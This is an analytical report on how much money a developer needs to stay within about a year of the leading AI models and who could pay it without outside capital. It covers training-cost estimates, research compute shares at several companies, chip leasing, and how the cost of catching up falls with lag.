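# The Minimum Capital Needed to Stay Near the AI Frontier, and Who Can Pay It Alone

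## The claim that near-frontier AI is affordable without outside capital

Developers train today's leading AI models by using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to process trillions of words of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The *frontier* is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the leaders are the developers of those models. A follower is a developer that reaches the same level of capability later, and its *lag* is the number of months in between. A follower with a lag of about a year or less is near the frontier.

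The leading AI developers have paid for their work with profits, share sales and, increasingly, debt. Followers spend much less. Some observers conclude that a well-funded company, a state or even a rich individual can stay near the frontier without outside capital, so a credit squeeze would slow only the largest projects. Whether they are right depends on how much it costs to follow the leaders and who has that much money.

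### The sell-off of January 2025

The claim affected stock prices on Monday, January 27, 2025. A week earlier DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Its researchers had put the cost of training the model R1 was built on at less than $6 million. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported for Reuters that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, lost $593 billion of market value that day, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 9.2 percent, its largest one-day drop since March 2020.

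Suppliers to the AI build-out took the heaviest losses. Vertiv, which makes data-center equipment, fell 29.9 percent and the power company Vistra fell 28.3 percent. The big buyers of chips fared better. Microsoft lost 2.1 percent and Meta's shares rose, as Morningstar's *AI stock rout* noted. The pattern fits a fear that AI would need less capital than investors had assumed. Morningstar's analyst Dan Romanoff described the worry as doubt about whether the technology companies' billions in capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers) were necessary. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s DeepSeek AI App Sends U.S. Tech Stocks Reeling* identified the premise in question as the idea that only large and well-capitalized companies could make breakthroughs. President Trump saw a possible saving, telling House Republicans that "you won't be spending as much and you'll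 get the same result," according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025).

By the next afternoon, as Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported, much of Wall Street considered the reaction overdone. The question outlived the sell-off, though, because the conclusion that investors briefly drew rests on several separate claims:

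1. Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year.
2. Followers can learn from the leaders what works, and so skip part of what the leaders spent.
3. The bill that remains is small enough for some companies, states and individuals to pay from their own means.
4. Tighter credit therefore restrains only the largest training runs.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. They have different advocates, most of whom were writing about something else (export controls, the spread of dangerous capabilities, or when superintelligence will arrive), and none argues for the whole argument.

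### Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the price of capability into two parts. Hardware turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithms turn FLOP into performance. If *i* is the money invested, the performance it buys is

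p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h stands for the operations a dollar buys and f_a for the performance that those operations yield. Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the FLOP per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a set accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Multiplied together, those rates make a fixed result about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

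The scattered evidence on language models points the same way as the evidence on image recognition. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year. Dario Amodei guessed at about fourfold in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published within days of the sell-off. On that trend, he argued, a model somewhat weaker than the American models of a year before ought to cost about eight times less than they did, so DeepSeek's low bill was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve." Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and was pressing for tighter American controls on chip exports. But he has independent support on how much computing DeepSeek used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,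 and Economics* (2025) applied the standard formulas that relate a model's size to the computing it needs and estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which agrees well with the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

Turning FLOP into money takes a further step, and a loose one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, use this conversion:

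cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One estimate for Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and a utilization of 15 to 35 percent in the main phase of training. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. With these figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the size that GPT-4 was the first to exceed, costs about $22 million at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, and between $12 million and $56 million across the full ranges. Cost estimates in this field often differ by that much even when they use the same assumptions about the model itself.

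### Matching a model once and keeping pace

According to Amodei's essay, when an innovation halves the cost of a given quality, companies keep their budgets and train better models, "limited only by the company's financial resources." Trump's version of the claim assumed that developers would save the money instead. Pilz and colleagues had already drawn the same distinction in general terms. Better efficiency has an *access effect*, which lets more actors reach a given level, and a *performance effect*, which lets every actor, including the richest, go further with the same money. If the richest also raise their budgets, the gap widens.

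A follower may want to match one past model or to stay a fixed distance behind a moving frontier, and the costs of these goals soon diverge. Suppose the leaders spend $100 million on a training run this year and, as Amodei guesses, a fixed level of capability gets four times cheaper each year. Suppose also that the leaders' spending grows two and a half times a year, the middle of the two- to threefold annual growth that Epoch AI found over eight years in the cost of the largest models, according to Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026). The costs would then be as follows.

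| Year | Leaders' training run | Re-creating the year-0 model | Staying one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | – | – |
| 1 | $250M | $25M | $25M |
| 2 | $625M | $6M | $63M |
| 3 | $1,563M | $1.6M | $156M |

Keeping pace with the frontier and matching only the old model cost the same in the first year. By the third year, keeping pace costs a hundred times more. A follower that keeps pace always pays a tenth of what the leaders pay, so its costs grow as fast as theirs. An actor that can comfortably afford the first year may not be able to afford the fourth.

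The table understates the follower's costs because it assumes that the follower gets every efficiency gain as soon as the leaders do. It also counts only training runs, and developers have substantial other costs.

### What followers can learn from the leaders

The *final training run* produces the released model. *Research compute* is all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and final runs, but not the computing that serves users. The costs developers publish usually cover only the final run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes earlier research and small-scale tests of architectures, algorithms and data from its figure. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly published 32-billion-parameter model, gives a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. It notes that this reflects applying the best recipe once, without the research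 ideas that could have substantially lengthened the timeline.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. If the leaders spend most of their money finding out what works, they reason, then a competitor that already knows "could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost." A follower might read the leaders' papers, hear rumors, study a leading model's behavior, or train on its outputs (distillation). Even a follower who knows only that something is possible has a better idea of where to look.

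The most plausible reason to think following is cheap is that followers can skip experiments by copying the leaders, but the evidence for this is thin. If followers skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of the leaders'. Denain and Wu could check this at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to list their shares. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 9.6 percent at OpenAI, as the theory predicts. At Z.ai it was 12.3 percent, which is hard to distinguish from OpenAI's share given the error bars. They call the result inconclusive. Both followers still spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, so copying had not let them skip the experiments.

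Leading developers can also stop publishing their methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so new methods spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. DeepSeek's R1 may also have appeared at an unusually good moment for followers. It was one of a new kind of model that learns to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training. Amodei wrote that all developers were then spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models, and expected it to end as budgets for the stage rose into the hundreds of millions and billions. He judged the pretrained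 model underneath R1, which did not benefit from this timing, to be level with American models seven to ten months older.

### Three kinds of money

An actor is *self-funded* if it pays for near-frontier AI from its own profits, wealth or budget, without new money from lenders or outside shareholders. These three sources are affected differently when credit tightens.

Profits are the safest source of funding, because a company with a large surplus can go on training models whatever the bond market does. *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (Axios, 2025) reported that some analysts for this reason saw OpenAI, which might need to borrow, as more vulnerable than Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the surplus can shrink. It is usually measured by free cash flow, the cash that a business brings in less its capital expenditure. Amazon's fell from $26 billion to $1 billion in a year because of spending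 on data centers, according to *Have delayed mega-IPOs intensified pressure on AI funding?* (Ficenec, 2026).

Cash already raised from shareholders is not self-funding, because outsiders supplied it, but investors who lose confidence cannot take it back. It delays the effects of a credit squeeze for a period that depends on how fast the developer spends. A laboratory with two years of cash will not be affected for two years, while one that planned to raise money next quarter will be affected then.

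A company's ability to raise new debt or equity depends on market conditions at the time. *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, an early 2026 analysis by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, found that AI financing was shifting from free cash flow to credit. The largest cloud companies had sold more than $100 billion of bonds in six months, and investors were already demanding up to 0.4 percentage points more interest on them. Most developers combine cash flow, debt and equity. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in 2026 despite being highly profitable, so a company that borrows may still have been able to train a near-frontier model without the loan.

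Fewer people than one might expect argue that some actors can pay alone. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, comes closest. Its study found that developers outside the largest companies train commercially and scientifically valuable models for between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of millions. But many of these models are specialized, and the same article calls the largest general models prohibitively expensive even for most major companies. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million hours on Nvidia H200 chips for Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions. At $2 to $3 an hour, that is $12 million to $18 million, which a rich country can easily afford, but it covers only one run and excludes experiments and staff.

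Money may not be the limit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded a hedge fund, as saying that money had "never been the problem" for the company and that the export bans on advanced chips had held it back instead. An actor with enough money to stay near the frontier can still be unable to buy the chips legally.

### Who would feel tighter credit

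The last claim, that a squeeze restrains only the largest runs, mostly appears in pieces about a market crash. The most concrete version is in a discussion thread, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*. One participant's conservative funding estimate leaves each company with about 5 gigawatts in 2028 for everything it does, while the current trend would require that much for training systems alone, so growth at the frontier would slow. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that in a bear market investors would push AI companies to build products that sell instead of racing toward superintelligence. A commenter replied that frontier work would then survive inside profitable technology giants or with state backing, which would mean that tight credit affects who leads more than how far AI advances.

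Other sources point to state funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects a crash to hit American companies hard, while China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital leaves it "more insulated," though not fully protected. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* suggests that authoritarian governments could keep the pursuit going. Neither article estimates the cost or how close to the frontier such funding would keep anyone.

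The word "only" is the weak point of the claim, because it requires that followers do not rely on the same capital markets as the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two followers whose accounts Denain and Wu could read, have public accounts because they sought outside capital, and both sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

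## What a year of near-frontier development costs

Over a year, a developer near the frontier pays for the final training run, other research compute, staff, and the data and annotation it buys. Annotation is human work on training data, such as writing example answers or ranking a model's responses. Companies that sell access to their models also pay to run them for customers. A developer that only does research, or that publishes its model for others to run, can avoid that cost.

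### The final run

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful test case because Western commentators have described it as frontier-class. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated the computing it needed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks, in this case 16 out of 896. A common rule of thumb for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, is

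FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the figure that the Chinese delivery company Meituan gave for its own model LongCat 2.0. The rule then gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below Cunningham's estimate of 2.4 × 10^25. Both estimates are proportional to the token count, so if Moonshot used 70 trillion tokens, the run was twice as large.

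Epoch AI's cost formula turns this into money. For the H800 at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, the calculation is:

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 27 million chip-hours

27 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $54 million

At 35 percent utilization and $1.50 an hour the cost falls to $29 million. At 15 percent and $3 it rises to $135 million.

The true figure could fall outside this range for several reasons. The estimate covers only pre-training, whereas Denain and Wu count the later stages as part of the final run. Reinforcement learning, one of those stages, is expensive per operation because the model spends most of its time generating answers, which uses little of a chip's theoretical speed. Denain and Wu put utilization during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If K3's reinforcement learning took a tenth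 as many operations as its pre-training and ran at 5 percent utilization, it would have added $27 million, or half the cost of pre-training.

Breakdowns add to the cost because a developer keeps paying rent on chips while they wait for a restart. Cunningham's LongCat estimate puts utilization at 30 percent while the run is working, and the run makes progress for 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time, so overall utilization is 12 to 23 percent. With the same losses on rented H800s, K3's pre-training would cost about $60 million to $110 million.

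Newer chips could lower the cost. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory finish a K3-sized run in about five days, using 6 million chip-hours compared with 27 million on the H800. A developer that can get GB300s would pay less than $54 million if they rent for less than about $9 an hour each.

### Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data

Denain and Wu found what shares of research compute went to final runs, so one can estimate the cost of a whole research program from the cost of its final run.

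Denain and Wu took OpenAI's share from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research compute from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. Companies pay for computing months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with its releases one quarter later. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. They then ran the cost formula 50,000 times with randomly drawn rents and utilization rates. Where a company had disclosed too little about a model, they also drew its FLOP count at random.

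The error bars on these shares are wide. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu put at a median of $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share of 12.3 percent may be too high, because the company's research compute figure covers only services it bought from others, not its own machines.

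Dividing K3's $54 million by each share gives the research compute for a program of that size:

- about $240 million at MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent
- about $440 million at Z.ai's share of 12.3 percent
- about $560 million at OpenAI's share of 9.6 percent

Using the interval for MiniMax without Hailuo, the result ranges from $230 million to $840 million. Cunningham's rougher guess, that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a program's computing, implies at least $270 million.

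Uncertainty about rents and utilization matters less here than it did for the final run alone, because Denain and Wu used the same assumptions to price MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs. If chips rent for more than $2 an hour, all three runs cost more, so the MiniMax and Z.ai shares rise too, and dividing K3's cost by those shares gives nearly the same result. That result depends mostly on how K3's FLOP count compares with those of MiniMax's and Z.ai's models, and therefore on Cunningham's guess about the number of tokens.

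Dividing by a share also assumes that experiments grow in step with the final run, which may not be true. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent about $32 million on all of its final runs in a year and Z.ai about $27 million, so K3's estimated run cost more than a year of final runs at either company. If each had trained a K3-sized model and left its other research compute unchanged, the total would have been about $160 million at MiniMax and $240 million at Z.ai. The true cost probably lies between the two methods' estimates. Some experiments, such as trial runs of smaller versions, have to grow with the final model or their results may not carry over, while others, such as comparing data sets on small models, can stay the same size.

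Older estimates of the cost of experiments are much lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumed that a model's total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run, based on evidence from GPT-3 and other models of that generation. The shares that Denain and Wu found correspond to 4.4 to 10.4 times. The older range would put K3's total computing cost at only $65 million to $220 million.

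### Staff and data

Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff costs for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors named in each paper, assumed for most of the models that a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their time on the project, and valued a full year's work at a median of $330,000 including shares. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, or 19 to 33 percent without the shares. These percentages are probably too high for current models because they use the low multiple for experiments.

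Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their listing documents. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in nine months and Z.ai spent $72 million in six, which is $64 million and $144 million at an annual rate. These sums cover all employees, including those who do no research, and include pay in shares, which uses no cash. A government laboratory has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay more in cash or persuade people to work for less.

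Spending on purchased data and annotation is harder to estimate because Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list it separately. Subtracting research compute, the computing that serves customers, and staff leaves $86 million of MiniMax's nine-month expenses and $48 million of Z.ai's six-month expenses. These amounts cover all other expenses, so they are upper limits on what the companies spent on data, unless they recorded some of that spending under another heading. Research compute also includes part of the cost of data, since developers use their own chips to generate synthetic data.

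The parts add up as follows for a developer that trains one K3-sized model in a year and otherwise spends like MiniMax or Z.ai:

| Cost in one year | Spending like MiniMax | Spending like Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $54M | $54M |
| Other research compute | $185M | $384M |
| Staff | $64M | $144M |
| Data and everything else | $115M | $96M |
| Total | $418M | $678M |

If other research compute does not grow with the final run, the totals fall to about $340 million and $480 million. So a year of near-frontier development costs somewhere between $300 million and $700 million for a developer that serves no customers and rents its chips, if K3 is a fair guide to the size of the final run. Excluding the cost of serving customers, MiniMax spent at an annual rate of $370 million in 2025 and Z.ai at $610 million. This is only a partial check on the totals, because the table takes its staff and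 other costs from the same accounts. But both followers already spend on this scale without a K3-sized run.

### Yearly research compute at four companies

Followers spend far less on research compute than the leaders:

| Company | Period | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5B |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about $4.1B |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | at least $5.9B, including internal use of its models |
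| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216M |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141M |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, although the periods do not quite match.

The figures for the Chinese companies are uncertain. Epoch AI's breakdown puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025, while Denain and Wu report $216 million for the year through June 2025. If both figures count the same things, Z.ai spent only about $33 million in the second half of 2024 and more than five times as much in the next six months, a yearly rate of $366 million. For MiniMax, Epoch AI's breakdown shows $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu report for twelve months. One of the two periods is presumably wrong. If MiniMax spent the money in nine months, its yearly rate was about $190 million.

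Anthropic's figure for 2025 comes from *The Information*, which reported in December that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year. Epoch AI treats the whole sum as research compute. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, is a better source. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyzes the accounts for the first half of that year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing of all kinds, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of its chatbot accounted for at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

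The split is approximate because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them. The remainder also includes office work that Anthropic's employees do with its models, which few people would call research compute. According to a chart caption in the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in those six months. If that total includes nearly all of the $5.93 billion, computing made up about 60 percent of it, and close to $4 billion went on staff, data and other costs. Anthropic's non-computing research costs for half a year would then be six times the highest yearly total in the table of followers' costs.

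Anthropic's spending has since risen further. It spent $9.9 billion on computing of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026), more than in the whole first half. If research kept its two-thirds share, it cost about $6.5 billion that quarter. OpenAI's $5 billion is also out of date. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement that puts OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The Chinese companies' figures end in the middle or autumn of 2025, so comparing them with the leaders' spending in late 2026 would be misleading.

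### Serving customers

The cost of serving customers depends on how many a company has. Epoch AI's breakdown gives these shares of total expenses for 2025:

- Anthropic: 28 percent
- MiniMax: 12 percent
- Z.ai: 3 percent

A research-only developer saves the cost of serving customers but gives up the revenue. All three companies earned more from customers than they spent on computing to serve them. MiniMax took in $53 million in nine months and spent $38 million on serving. Z.ai took in $27 million in six months and spent $9 million. The difference covered about 5 percent of MiniMax's other expenses and 6 percent of Z.ai's, so serving customers does little to reduce the net costs of followers of this size. In 2026, however, Anthropic's customers pay for most of its research.

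Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing capacity. A company in that position has to decide every day whether its chips are worth more serving customers or running experiments. A state laboratory or privately funded institute with no customers can use all of its chips for research, and it knows in advance how many it needs.

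### Renting, leasing and buying chips

The cash a developer needs before it can start a training run differs from the cost of the run and depends on how the developer gets its chips.

A developer that buys chips still owns them when the run is over, though they are worth less. The *amortized cost* of a run is the value that the chips lose while the run uses them. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, which leaves them worth about 72 percent of their price after a year. Their approximation is

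amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value. For GPT-4 they estimated an amortized cost of $40 million, including electricity. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, twenty times as much. Across the models they studied, the purchase price was between ten and a hundred times the amortized cost.

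Renting chips costs less than buying them outright but more than their amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice their amortized estimates. The rent covers the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit as well as the chips' loss in value, and the customer also pays for the option to stop renting.

K3's training run used an estimated 27 million chip-hours, which would take about 12,500 H800s running for 90 days. Renting them costs $54 million, or $18 million a month. If the amortized cost of owning them is half the rent, it comes to $27 million for the run. New chips lose about 8 percent of their value in 90 days, so the cluster is worth about $340 million, or $27,000 per chip including servers and network. A buyer needs that $340 million before training starts, about six times what a renter pays over the whole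 run.

The comparison between renting and buying chips changes for a full research program. At Z.ai's share, $440 million of research compute a year would keep about 25,000 rented chips running continuously. Those chips would cost about $675 million to buy, so the rent would exceed the purchase price after about a year and a half. An owner's chips would then still be worth around 60 percent of what they cost. Owners also pay for buildings, repairs and electricity, so buying takes longer to become cheaper. Buying is probably cheaper for a follower that has the cash and plans to continue for several years, but one that wants to match a single model once should rent.

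| | Cash needed before the start | Cost over the first year | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting 25,000 chips | about $37M a month | $440M | nothing |
| Buying 25,000 chips | $675M | about $190M in lost value, plus running costs | chips worth about $485M |

The two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, rent most or all of their research compute, so neither had to raise enough money to buy a cluster before it could train a model. MiniMax uses only cloud services, while Z.ai gets most of its compute from outside providers and owns and leases some equipment.

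The leaders increasingly get chips in a third way, by signing long contracts. Anthropic's computing bill consists of cloud fees, data-center rent, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its contracts include five-year leases from Broadcom on Google-designed chips, with rent of about $161 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Another agreement, with Google, commits Anthropic to at least $114.5 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments mostly begin when the chips arrive, so the developer needs little cash at the start but takes on an obligation that resembles debt. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled about $895 billion by early November 2026, with $69.8 billion of that due within twelve months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

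Developers pay more for computing without a long contract. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements. The extra expense was the main reason the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Some contracts can be cancelled after an initial period. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027.

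A follower that rents by the month is in the position Anthropic was in with its short-term capacity. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for models released in 2024 and 2025, but a developer seeking thousands of chips at short notice in a tighter market may pay more. At $4 an hour, K3's final run would cost $108 million, and a research program like Z.ai's would cost almost $900 million in computing alone.

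Chinese developers that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips need larger clusters. Cunningham estimates that a K3-sized final run would take about 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for 90 days, or 81,000 for 30 days. A whole program at that scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 of them for much of a year. The developer would have to keep them for its own use throughout, because experiments go on for months before the final run.

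## How the cost of following depends on the lag

A year of development at the scale of Kimi K3 costs an estimated $300 million to $700 million. How close that spending keeps a developer to the leaders depends on two opposing trends. The leaders spend more over time, but each level of capability gets cheaper to match after they reach it. A follower that accepts a longer lag benefits from both trends, because it aims for an older model that cost less to develop originally and has since become even cheaper to match.

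### How fast the leaders' costs rise

Cottier and colleagues measured the first trend on 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training FLOP at release. From 2016 to 2023, the cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Extending that trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

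Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, now estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year. Its other figures imply a similar rate of about 3.4, since the FLOP used in those runs grow fivefold a year and a dollar of AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Over three years, the leaders' costs rise 14-fold at the older rate of 2.4 times a year and 43-fold at the newer one.

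### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

Estimates of the second trend range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. They measure different things, and all are based on little data.

In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

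The usual estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls threefold a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, restates this as halving roughly every eight months. The 2024 paper's data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss the gains from teaching models to reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. It also reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 method assumes every developer has equally good software at a given date, and that without this assumption the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

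Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. Their difficulty was that most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models from different periods. They therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They then related capability to computing:

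C = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra FLOP, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share one recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models that did not learn from a stronger one, b rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed to reach a fixed C therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

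The weak point is k, because its estimate rests on only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1 to 50. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, regardless of capability, and got ninefold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate and most directly measures what matters to a follower. It distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much better methods add to the best models. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computing needed to reach an existing level falls, with all the help that existing models can give. The paper measures catch-up progress using a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence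 Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment of which lines were reliable.

Individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the estimates are very noisy. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far fewer FLOP. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of computing, since methods did not improve that much in a week. A critic in the comments on the full post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that such inefficient models drove the result. When the author reran the analysis without Grok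 3 and the largest version of Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that objection.

Two other objections still held. Developers tune newer models to the benchmarks more heavily, and reasoning models reduce the computing needed for training by using more each time they answer. Even so, the two sides made similar forecasts for the following year. For one level of capability, the author predicted a 20-fold fall and the critic about a 13-fold fall, though the critic warned that this kind of measure tends to give figures that are too high.

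The Epoch AI essay's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but it gives two reasons such numbers may mislead. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, including data that stronger models generate, so a follower benefits only if it can get similar data. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run. In one experiment the essay describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise estimates that the transformer cuts the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Followers that train smaller models would miss part of these gains.

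For a follower, the threefold estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out post-training and because followers can use existing models. The sixtyfold estimate depends on one person's weights and a few extreme lines. A factor between 6 and 16 fits the evidence better, though none of these studies can rule out the rest of the range.

### The follower's bill

Suppose the leaders' final run costs F today and that this cost has grown by a factor *a* each year. The frontier run of L years ago then cost F ÷ a^L. If a fixed level gets cheaper by a factor *d* each year, matching that old run today costs d^L times less again:

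follower's cost = F ÷ (a × d)^L

With *a* = 3.5 and *d* = 3, the product *a* × *d* is 10.5. A follower four months behind is a third of a year behind, so it pays the leaders' bill divided by the cube root of 10.5, which is 2.19. That is 46 percent of the bill. A follower a full year behind pays 1 ÷ 10.5 of the bill, or 9.5 percent. The shares for the other estimates of *d* are as follows.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
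|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 46% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 6-fold | 36% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 16-fold | 26% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 60-fold | 17% | 4% | 0.5% |

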